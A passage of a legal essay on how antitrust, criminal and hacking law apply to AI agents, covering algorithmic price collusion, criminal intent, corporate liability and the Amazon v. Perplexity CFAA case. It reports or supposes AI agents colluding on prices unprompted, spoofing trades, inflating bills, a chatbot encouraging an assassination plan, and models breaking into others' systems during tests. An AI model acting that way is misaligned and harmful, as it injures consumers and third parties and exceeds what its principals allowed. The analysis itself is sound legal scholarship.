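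Joseph Harrington, an economist, thinks the agreement requirement makes less sense for software than for people. Courts look for communication because they cannot observe whether a manager plans to retaliate against a rival's price cuts. But they can inspect a pricing program or test how it responds to a price cut. He has proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not their owners agreed to anything. A court could also order a firm to change such a program, which answers much of the practical objection to regulating parallel pricing. However, the court would have to distinguish a program that punishes price cuts from one that matches them to keep customers, and the two can look alike.

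### When the agents do talk

AI agents that can write to each other can collude on prices by explicit agreement. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, competing against three other models in the company's vending-machine simulation, had proposed common prices to all of them without any human telling it to. The rivals agreed and raised their prices.

If two real shops' agents exchanged such messages, a civil court might well find an agreement. Electronic-transaction statutes let software form a contract that no human has reviewed, and section 1 uses the word "contract". It would be odd if a shopkeeper could enforce her agent's deal with a wholesaler but disown its deal with a competitor. But the Supreme Court has described an unlawful agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and neither owner consciously made one. No court appears to have decided the point.

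A criminal conviction would be much harder to obtain, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence. An owner who has never seen the messages lacks that intent. If she reads them and keeps charging the agreed price, prosecutors could argue that she has joined the conspiracy.

### RealPage, Cendyn and shared pricing software

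The cases that have reached American courts involve competitors who buy pricing software from the same company. Plaintiffs in these cases can look for an agreement in the humans' decisions to sign up and share data, so they don't have to find one in what the software learned.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private lease data, which it used to recommend higher rents to all of them. In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville let the main claims over apartment rents proceed. He was most persuaded by evidence that each landlord handed over its data knowing that RealPage would require the same of its competitors and use everyone's data to recommend rents. He declined to treat the scheme as automatically unlawful, so the tenants would have to prove that it harmed competition.

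The US Department of Justice and eight states brought their own case in August 2024. They argued that sharing the data was unlawful in itself, which reduced the need to show that landlords had agreed on particular rents. RealPage and the Department announced a settlement in November 2025. It bars RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, but allows the company to train its models on such data once it is at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

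In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests claimed that Cendyn's software had raised room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. The trial judge dismissed the case because the hotels had signed up at different times over about a decade, remained free to reject the recommended prices, and did not pool confidential information through the software. On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued only that their separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025, reasoning that buying the same product as a competitor does not restrain competition, even if the product leads both buyers to charge more.

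In these cases, liability depends more on the use of private data than on how sophisticated the software is. A court can treat a landlord as joining a scheme if it gives confidential lease terms to a firm that serves its rivals, but not a hotel that lets software read public prices. Two language-model agents that watch each other's websites resemble the hotels, even if they raise prices more effectively than RealPage did.

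California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data, public or private, to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately forbids coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes all cases under California's main antitrust statute easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that competitors acted independently.

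The easier pleading rule may matter most for AI agents, since a plaintiff could obtain the instructions and logs that show whether anyone arranged the high prices. The plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy at trial. Two rucksack shops that pay for the same AI model and give it each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but without an agreement or coercion they have not broken the new law. If each shop uses a different model, the definition of a common pricing algorithm may not cover them, even if both have learned to charge $110.

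## Crimes that require a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind, and prosecutors must normally prove that the defendant had that state of mind at the time of the act, as Just Security explains. A woman who plans to run over her neighbour, changes her mind and hits him by accident a week later has not murdered him, because she no longer had the intent when she hit him.

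A person can be guilty of a crime even if the harm comes after she acts. Someone who posts a poisoned cake is guilty of murder even if she is asleep when the victim eats it, because she wanted him dead when she posted it. In the same way, a person who launches an AI agent to commit a fraud is guilty of whatever fraud it carries out for her. Her guilt is harder to establish if she launches it for an honest purpose and it later does something that would be a crime if a human did it. She had no guilty mind when she launched it, and she was not acting when the harmful conduct took place. The software's conduct may not even count as an act, which the *Model Penal Code* defines as "a bodily movement".

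### The trading firm

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when the staff are unavailable. The firm trains the agent to maximise returns and programs it not to break federal securities law. Nobody notices that the training material includes a copy of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress expressly banned spoofing. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. (The ban covers futures, not shares, so assume that the firm trades both.)

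A human trader who did this could go to prison for up to ten years. The outdated copy of the Code would not help him, because a conviction would require only that he knew what he was doing, not that he knew it was illegal. But nobody at the firm placed these orders, knew about them or planned to cancel them. Peterson and Nolette conclude that the staff were careless at worst, which is not enough for a conviction.

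In another example, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After a few months, the agent decides that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning billing codes that inflate the charges. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human did.

Criminal law has several ways to convict a person for someone else's conduct. Each requires the prosecution to prove something about a human being.

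### Using a dupe

Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who uses a child or a dupe to commit a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself. In a sixteenth-century English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she knew nothing about the poison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies this doctrine to AI.

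The federal version, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he or another performed it. According to the revisers' note, this covers a defendant who works through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". "Instrumentality" describes software well, though software cannot be an innocent agent in the usual sense because it is not a person.

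Some state laws are narrower. *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* (2023), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires the defendant to cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act. The treatise chapter *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* describes the model for this rule as covering an "innocent instrumentality", but New Jersey's statute requires a person, and a program is not one. This would matter little to prosecutors, who could treat the AI agent as a tool and charge the defendant with committing the crime herself.

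The main limit is the defendant's own state of mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), federal prosecutors must prove that the defendant had the intent the underlying crime requires and purposely caused the intermediary to perform the act. The trading firm's staff did not have that intent and did not purposely cause the act.

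Krook also shows how both the user of an AI agent and the people the agent hires can be innocent. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers online to register a company and organise meetings. The freelancers are innocent if they do not know what they are helping to build. Prosecutors would charge a human organiser, but here the organiser is software and its user never wanted a pyramid scheme.

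### Accomplices and conspirators

A getaway driver is guilty of the robbery because he helped the robbers and wanted them to succeed. To convict him of aiding and abetting, federal prosecutors must prove that he knew about the crime while he could still walk away. They must also prove that somebody committed it, although they need not convict or even identify that person. The trading firm therefore cannot be guilty of aiding and abetting if only the AI agent spoofed, because nobody committed the crime of spoofing.

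The requirement that an accomplice be human also matters when AI encourages a person to commit a crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed". He told it that he planned to kill the Queen, and it called this wise. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle and arrested him. Krook argues that a human who gave those answers would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. The chatbot could not be an accessory, and its developer would have been one only if somebody there had known of the plan and meant to encourage it.

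Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. American law treats it as a separate crime because a group is more likely than an individual to succeed and its members are less likely to back out. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of a man and a woman for conspiring to transport her across state lines for sex. The Court held that the statute did not punish a woman who merely consented to the journey, and that the man could not be guilty of conspiracy because nobody else had conspired with him.

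A user and an AI agent cannot conspire, because the partner in a conspiracy must be a person. This is true even in the many states that will convict a defendant whose partner was only pretending to agree, such as an undercover officer. The user can still be guilty of attempting the crime, though usually only after taking a substantial step towards it.

In federal courts, a human ringleader is also generally liable for crimes that his co-conspirators foreseeably commit to further the scheme, a risk that the user of an AI agent does not face. Suppose a user orders an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list, and it also wipes the rival's server to hide the theft. Prosecutors must prove that he had the state of mind required for each crime, whereas he could be guilty of both under the conspiracy rule if a human partner had done the same. Krook thinks a user in England would be responsible for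 a larger crime of the same kind if he had foreseen it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that test for accomplices in *R v Jogee* (2016) and now treats foresight only as evidence of intent.

### Choosing not to know

A defendant who avoids learning the facts can sometimes still be convicted of a crime that requires knowledge. The leading American definition of willful blindness comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha had bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its appearance to make a fryer for sale in the United States. Its chief executive knew that fryers made for overseas markets rarely carry American patent markings. He also hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell the lawyer that the product was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as knowing about SEB's patent.

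Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a substantial risk is not enough.

If the hospital's finance manager strongly suspects that the AI agent is inflating its bills and tells the auditors to skip every invoice it prepared, she meets both requirements. If she just never gets round to checking, she probably does not meet the second. Her reasons may also matter. In his dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy thought it far from obvious that people who avoid the truth are always as guilty as those who know it. He gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying. A hospital might similarly restrict access to the agent's files to protect its patients' privacy.

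Willful blindness is less useful against the trading firm. When the firm launches the agent, there is no spoofing for anyone to avoid learning about, only a chance that the agent will spoof later. The doctrine can also establish only knowledge, but the ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order.

### Recklessness at launch

A charge based on recklessness can treat launching an AI agent as the criminal act, so the person who launched it supplies both the act and the state of mind. Imagine a warehouse manager who lets an agent drive the forklifts, although it has nearly hit two workers in a week. The agent then hits and kills a third worker. To convict the manager of manslaughter in many states, prosecutors would have to prove that she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, ignored it and thereby caused the death. They would not have to explain why the agent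 steered into the worker, because her crime was putting it in charge of the forklifts.

This works for deaths and injuries because many crimes that cover them require only recklessness. But the crimes AI agents are most likely to imitate in an office, such as health care fraud, spoofing and computer hacking, mostly require knowledge or intent.

### The president and the rats

A few American crimes require no guilty mind, and the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to charge senior managers with them personally. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, although the jury could not agree whether the company was guilty.

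John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. Federal inspectors warned him in 1970 about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse, and Acme received another letter in January 1972 about its Baltimore warehouse. Park asked what was being done, learned that a divisional vice president was dealing with it, and left it to him. A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $50 on each count.

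The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the rats. A manager can produce evidence that he was powerless, because the statute does not require what is "objectively impossible". The government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

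This doctrine works unusually well for AI agents. If an agent managing Acme's warehouse cancelled pest control to save money, the company's president could still be guilty, because storing food among rats is an offence regardless of anyone's state of mind. He could argue that he was powerless over software that nobody fully understands, but he could have required a human to approve such cancellations, or not used the agent.

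Peterson and Nolette suggest extending the doctrine to other fields in which companies use AI agents. It currently covers mainly minor offences under food, drug and similar public-welfare statutes. They cite decisions holding that the Constitution generally forbids imprisoning people for someone else's acts when they are not personally to blame. Courts have allowed short sentences, however. In 2016, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld three months in prison for each of two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. The executives had not known the eggs were contaminated, but the court thought they had been careless.

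Extending the responsible officer doctrine to spoofing would not be enough to convict the trading firm's managers. The doctrine makes officers liable for a violation, and there is no spoofing violation without an intent to cancel. Congress would also have to remove intent from the ban, which would then cover traders who cancel orders to change their prices in response to news.

### Companies with nobody guilty inside

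Prosecutors might prefer to charge the company itself. Under respondeat superior, the criminal counterpart of vicarious liability, an American company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is true even if the company trained him properly and told him not to do it. However, the doctrine attributes the employee's whole crime to the company, including his state of mind. Peterson and Nolette quote an appeals court's statement that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

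English law used to be much narrower. To convict a company, prosecutors had to find a guilty person who was its "directing mind and will", which usually meant someone at the top. This made larger companies harder to convict. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket avoided conviction over a misleading price for washing powder because the manager at fault ran only one of its hundreds of shops.

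Parliament has since changed this twice. From December 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if one of its senior managers committed it (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*). Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that rule on 29 June 2026 and covers every offence throughout the United Kingdom. The manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The older test still applies alongside the new one, and prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised the manager's conduct or knew of it (Mondaq). According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), the company cannot use its compliance procedures as a defence.

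Section 250 defines a senior manager as "an individual" who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. Osborne Clarke stresses that a person's real influence matters more than their job title. An AI agent that runs a small firm's whole trading desk may have more influence over the firm than most of the managers do, but it falls outside the definition because it is not an individual.

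In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) observes that both countries' rules require a human with a guilty mind, and that no offence clearly covers the 2026 intrusions by AI models that were being tested. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud has a similar limit. A court can convict a large organisation that lacked reasonable procedures, but only if a person associated with the organisation has committed a fraud.

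These rules give companies a bad incentive to replace people with AI agents. If the trading firm employs ten human traders and one of them spoofs to increase its profits, the firm is guilty despite its training sessions and rule book. If it replaces all ten with an AI agent that spoofs far more, there may be no person whose guilt the law can attribute to the firm.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing law can already deal with conduct by AI agents. In their view, courts infer intent, impute it to others and sometimes invent it when a rule requires it, so legal intent has never been simply a record of what someone was thinking. They treat AI agents as "non-personal agents" whose conduct can be attributed to the humans and companies behind them through respondeat superior and similar doctrines.

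This is convincing for contracts, where courts already hold people to orders that nobody read, but much less so for crimes. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's completed crime to the employer, and the AI agent has not committed one. A court would have to invent the agent's intent before attributing it to the firm. Federal judges have had no power to create new crimes since 1812, and convicting a company on an intent that no human had would come close to creating one.

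### Three versions of the weekend

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) divides hacking by AI agents into three situations in which the user's guilt differs greatly. In the first, the user orders the crime. In the second, the user gives a vague goal to an agent they know is risky. In the third, nobody could have anticipated what the agent did.

Suppose the head trader tells the agent to place large orders over the weekend and cancel them before anyone can accept. He and the firm are both guilty of spoofing. His instruction proves that he intended the cancellations, and the agent is only his tool. The American government takes the same view of hacking. An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

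Now suppose he tells the agent only to make as much money as it can by Monday, although he has seen it spoof during tests. A jury could infer that he wanted it to spoof again if it had done so in nearly every test, but if it spoofed in one test out of twenty, he took a risk, which is recklessness and not enough to convict him. Alston & Bird expect courts to ask whether the crime was foreseeable enough for the deployment to count as knowing participation. That test is too loose, because someone who fails to foresee a foreseeable crime is only negligent.

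Prosecutors may also decide that such a case is not worth bringing. In 2014, two artists in Switzerland gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market and displayed what arrived. Among other things, the program bought ecstasy pills. It was far simpler than an AI agent, and the artists obviously knew that it might buy something illegal. The police seized the exhibition, but prosecutors charged nobody and returned everything except the pills.

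The last situation is the one Peterson and Nolette describe. The firm told its agent to obey the law, had seen no sign of trouble and did not know about the outdated Code. They are right that nobody is guilty of what happened that weekend. Their argument is weaker once the staff return, because a head trader who reads the order records on Monday and lets the agent continue can no longer claim ignorance.

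He could object that he did nothing on Monday. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument in *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and went to sleep in another room. He was guilty of arson because he had started the fire by accident and then failed to deal with it once he knew. American courts do not all follow this reasoning, but prosecutors could also describe leaving the agent connected to the firm's account as a decision to go on trading.

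Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely on civil penalties at first. They think jurors will eventually become familiar enough with AI agents to find that people in the firm's position acted "knowingly". Familiarity may make jurors less willing to believe a trader who claims he suspected nothing, but if they do believe him, they still cannot find that he acted knowingly.

### Punishing the AI agent

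Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, has argued since 2010 that courts could convict the AI itself. He says a crime consists of an external element and a mental one, and anything that meets both can be guilty. He defines knowledge as taking in and processing facts, and intent as having an aim. By these definitions, software can have both. He treats deleting the software as the equivalent of the death penalty, and taking it out of use for a period as the equivalent of prison.

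In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the idea of convicting AI systems seriously but reject it. They point out that courts already punish companies, which have no minds either. Convicting an AI system might publicly condemn a wrong for which no human is to blame, and the risk of losing a valuable system might make developers more careful. But conviction would require radical legal changes, and treating software as a defendant could lead to claims that it also has rights. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, along with wider civil liability.

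Others see the choice between persons and things as the obstacle. A project described in *AI Crime*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposes a category for AI agents between the two. *Forms of Robot Liability* suggests that treating a robot's movements as criminal acts becomes more plausible as robots look and behave more like humans. Resemblance to humans seems a poor reason to punish, since a trading program with no human likeness can do more damage than a humanoid robot.

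AI agents differ most from companies in what punishing them achieves. A fine takes money from a company's owners, who can replace the managers. An AI agent has no money, and if a court orders it deleted, its owner can start another copy within a minute. Deleting the underlying model would hurt the developer, but also every customer who uses it lawfully. If a particular agent is dangerous, a civil court can order its owner to switch it off without first finding the software guilty of a crime.

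## Computer hacking laws and the first appellate ruling on AI agents

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Prosecutors use it against people who break into computers, and victims can sue under it. Most of its offences require that a person meant to get into a computer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied it to a shopping agent that customers had sent to Amazon's website against Amazon's wishes. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, although no human had told them to.

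### What the CFAA requires

Section 1030(a)(2), the clause at issue in the Amazon case, punishes "whoever" obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they are allowed. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

In the CFAA, "whoever" means a person, which the Act defines as an individual, a firm, a government body or another "legal or other entity". That definition includes companies but, on any ordinary reading, not programs.

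"Intentionally" is a strict requirement. Congress adopted the word in 1986 to replace the original "knowingly". The Senate committee behind the change wanted to exclude access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" and to punish people with a "clear intent to enter, without proper authorization" someone else's files.

The phrase "without authorization" has caused the most litigation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person who is allowed to see information does not violate the law by looking at it for a bad reason. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that copying public web pages is not unauthorised access either. After these decisions, breaking a website's rules is usually not by itself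 a crime under the CFAA.

Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, which includes making data or a system unavailable. Its three offences require different mental states:

| Clause | Mental state about getting in | Mental state about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intent | None, as no damage is necessary |
| (a)(5)(A) | None, but the defendant must knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage |
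| (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness about damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intent | None, but there must be both damage and loss |

The distinctions matter when software causes unintended damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a Porsche owner sued in a federal court in Georgia, alleging that an over-the-air update had left his car's dashboard system restarting endlessly. A manufacturer that sends a faulty update intends to reach the car's computer but not to damage it, so clause (A) doesn't fit. Clauses (B) and (C) might, if the owner had not authorised the update.

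A victim of a CFAA violation can sue the violator for compensation or an order to stop, but usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in counts towards the $5,000. The victim must also prove every element of the offence, including intent, and the CFAA expressly rules out claims over negligent software design.

### A browser that shops

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) describes how the two work together. If a user asks the Assistant to find walking socks on Amazon, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step and send back an instruction.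 The Assistant carries it out, perhaps by clicking on a product, and the browser requests the next page. Every request to Amazon comes from the user's computer and, if she has logged in, from her account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want the company's AI products in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Perplexity's to show when the Assistant was active, but Perplexity refused. This refusal was at the core of the dispute, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), since Amazon could have used the label to block the Assistant. Amazon found another way to detect Comet and blocked it, but Perplexity released an update that got around the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

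In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It objected that Perplexity's terms allowed Perplexity to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also complained that Comet did not let shoppers add items to a delivery already on its way, which reduces the number of packages.

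Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court decides the case. It barred Perplexity from using Comet to reach password-protected parts of Amazon and required it to delete the data it had collected, Search Engine Land reported. Chesney reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission did not change this.

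Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site where people could manage several social networks at once. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address. The Ninth Circuit compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and walks into the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw him out even though his friend let him use the key. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the case established that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. No court had applied it to AI agents before Chesney did.

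The Ninth Circuit put the judge's order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who accessed Amazon?

The appeal judges seemed unsure at the hearing in June. Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 statute was "not really built" for AI, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

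On 4 August 2026, the judges ruled for Perplexity without answering him. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes at length from the opinion, written by Judge Milan Smith. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". (The definition of "whoever" that he cited belongs to the federal firearms chapter, but the CFAA's own definition of a person leads to the same result.) The Assistant therefore could not be the one that accessed Amazon, and Smith had to choose between the two parties behind it.

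Smith concluded that the user, with the Assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's servers. Following *Van Buren*, he took access to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it, and Smith held that this did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

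Smith thought *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the judges in that case had spent most of their analysis on authorisation. Ropes & Gray said the judges had assumed, without examining the point at length, that Power accessed Facebook. Smith also considered a 2022 case in which a trial judge found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers, because it only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. He recognised that the Assistant does more than collect data, so neither case was a close match.

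Smith supported his reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a genuinely ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a lawsuit between companies, because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. He reasoned that if Perplexity had hacked Amazon, Perplexity's users might also be criminals for helping it get in. He doubted that Congress had wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

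Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason. Smith also thought the injunction would do more harm than good. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best price or product, but he expected shoppers to blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. He found little evidence of a security risk. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes him as writing that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

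The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's acts under other laws. It is also a prediction about who will probably win, based on the evidence available at an early stage of the case.

### Amazon's side of the argument

Amazon's position is better than internet lawyers' warm response to the ruling suggests. Before the ruling, McCarthy had called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, praised the appeal court's "commonsense technical interpretation".

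Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't show whose tool it is. When a user asks for socks, Perplexity's servers decide which page to open, which button to click and when to check out, and the user may not be watching. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that servers giving these directions are not passive. Someone who opens a safe by remote control has surely opened it, even if the robot arm belongs to the customer standing beside it. The court bases its answer on which computer sends the request, and hardly considers which company decided that it should be sent.

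Amazon should have had an easier case under the California statute, which also forbids knowingly causing a computer "to be accessed" without permission. Perplexity's instructions cause the browser to ask Amazon for its next page. Smith replied, correctly, that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, but that doesn't explain why a company that chooses each step has not caused the access.

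English law would make this dispute simpler. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he makes any computer perform a function, intending to gain unauthorised access to data or to enable someone to gain it, and knows that the access is unauthorised. Perplexity makes its own servers perform a function so that the Assistant can use Amazon's site. An English court could therefore address the real disagreement, whether Amazon's refusal outweighs its customers' permission, without first deciding who accessed the site.

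Smith's concern about the users is the best argument on the other side, because a law that turned millions of shoppers into accessories to hacking would be absurd. But a court could avoid that result more directly. Aiding a crime requires intending to help commit it, and a shopper who has never heard of Amazon's letter to Perplexity doesn't intend that.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the panel had ignored *Power Ventures* and failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact. It also warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, and said that website owners were best placed to guard against them (quoted in MLex, 2026). The objection about *Power Ventures* has some force, since Power's users had also let Power into their accounts. The objection about the facts is weaker, because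 the panel found that both companies described the technology in much the same way. On 10 September, the court denied Amazon's request and left the ruling in place.

### Agents that run on a company's own servers

Comet runs on the user's computer, but many AI agents don't. OpenAI's Operator, for example, used a browser on OpenAI's computers while the user watched remotely. When such an agent visits Amazon, the request comes from the AI company's machine, so Smith's main reason for ruling out Perplexity doesn't apply.

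Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) concludes that agents will carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay or if the company has more control over them. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their agents visit.

An AI company could still argue that the user is the one accessing Amazon, through a rented browser. This argument has a respectable precedent in *Cablevision*, a 2008 copyright case about a cable company that let customers record television programmes on equipment at its premises. An appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, uses the case to show students how uncertain it is who acts online. He also points to a 2007 case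 that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats, even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves.

*Cablevision* is of limited help to an AI company because a customer who records a programme has chosen that programme, while a user who asks for socks has not chosen any of the pages the agent will open. If courts follow *Power Ventures* for agents that run remotely, an AI company that receives a clear letter telling it to stay out would have to stop or risk liability under the CFAA. Two agents could then do the same shopping, and only the one whose browser runs on the company's machines would break the law. This distinction is strange, and it gives developers a reason to move the browser onto the customer's laptop even though doing so would not make anybody safer.

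### Back to the trial court

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Smith had written in a footnote that the ruling did not prevent Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service for users. This approach worked for LinkedIn, which had failed to use the CFAA to stop hiQ from copying public profiles. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

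A contract claim is difficult because Amazon's customers agreed to its terms, and Amazon will not want to sue them. It could try to show that Perplexity also agreed to the terms, or that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break them. Wilson Sonsini lists interference with contracts among the claims the ruling did not address. Amazon's warnings did not help it prove access, but they would help an interference claim as evidence that Perplexity acted knowingly.

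On 21 September 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, contrary to what Perplexity had told the judges. If Amazon can prove the direct contact, the August ruling will lose its factual basis.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Shoppers who used Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

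### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The CFAA is harder to apply to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

If a human employee had broken into these systems on purpose, prosecutors would have an ordinary hacking case. Nobody would have given the employee permission to enter, so the arguments about shoppers and their accounts would not arise. It is probably also easier to determine who accessed the victims' computers than it was in Perplexity's case. An AI company normally runs its tests on machines it owns or rents, not through a customer's laptop, so there is no customer to treat as the user.

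The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can find weaknesses in a practice network by having it try to break in. This is lawful because the laboratory owns the network, but the model ends up in a stranger's system. Nobody at the laboratory intended that entry, and the model's own aims do not count legally.

A prosecutor might answer that the researchers intended the model to use computers, and that it then used one without permission. The Senate committee's explanation weighs against this reading because it describes an intent to enter someone else's files without authorisation. The prosecutor also cannot rely on the rule that a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder, because that rule transfers a guilty intent from one victim to another, and an intent to break into one's own practice network is not a guilty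 one.

### Morris and his worm

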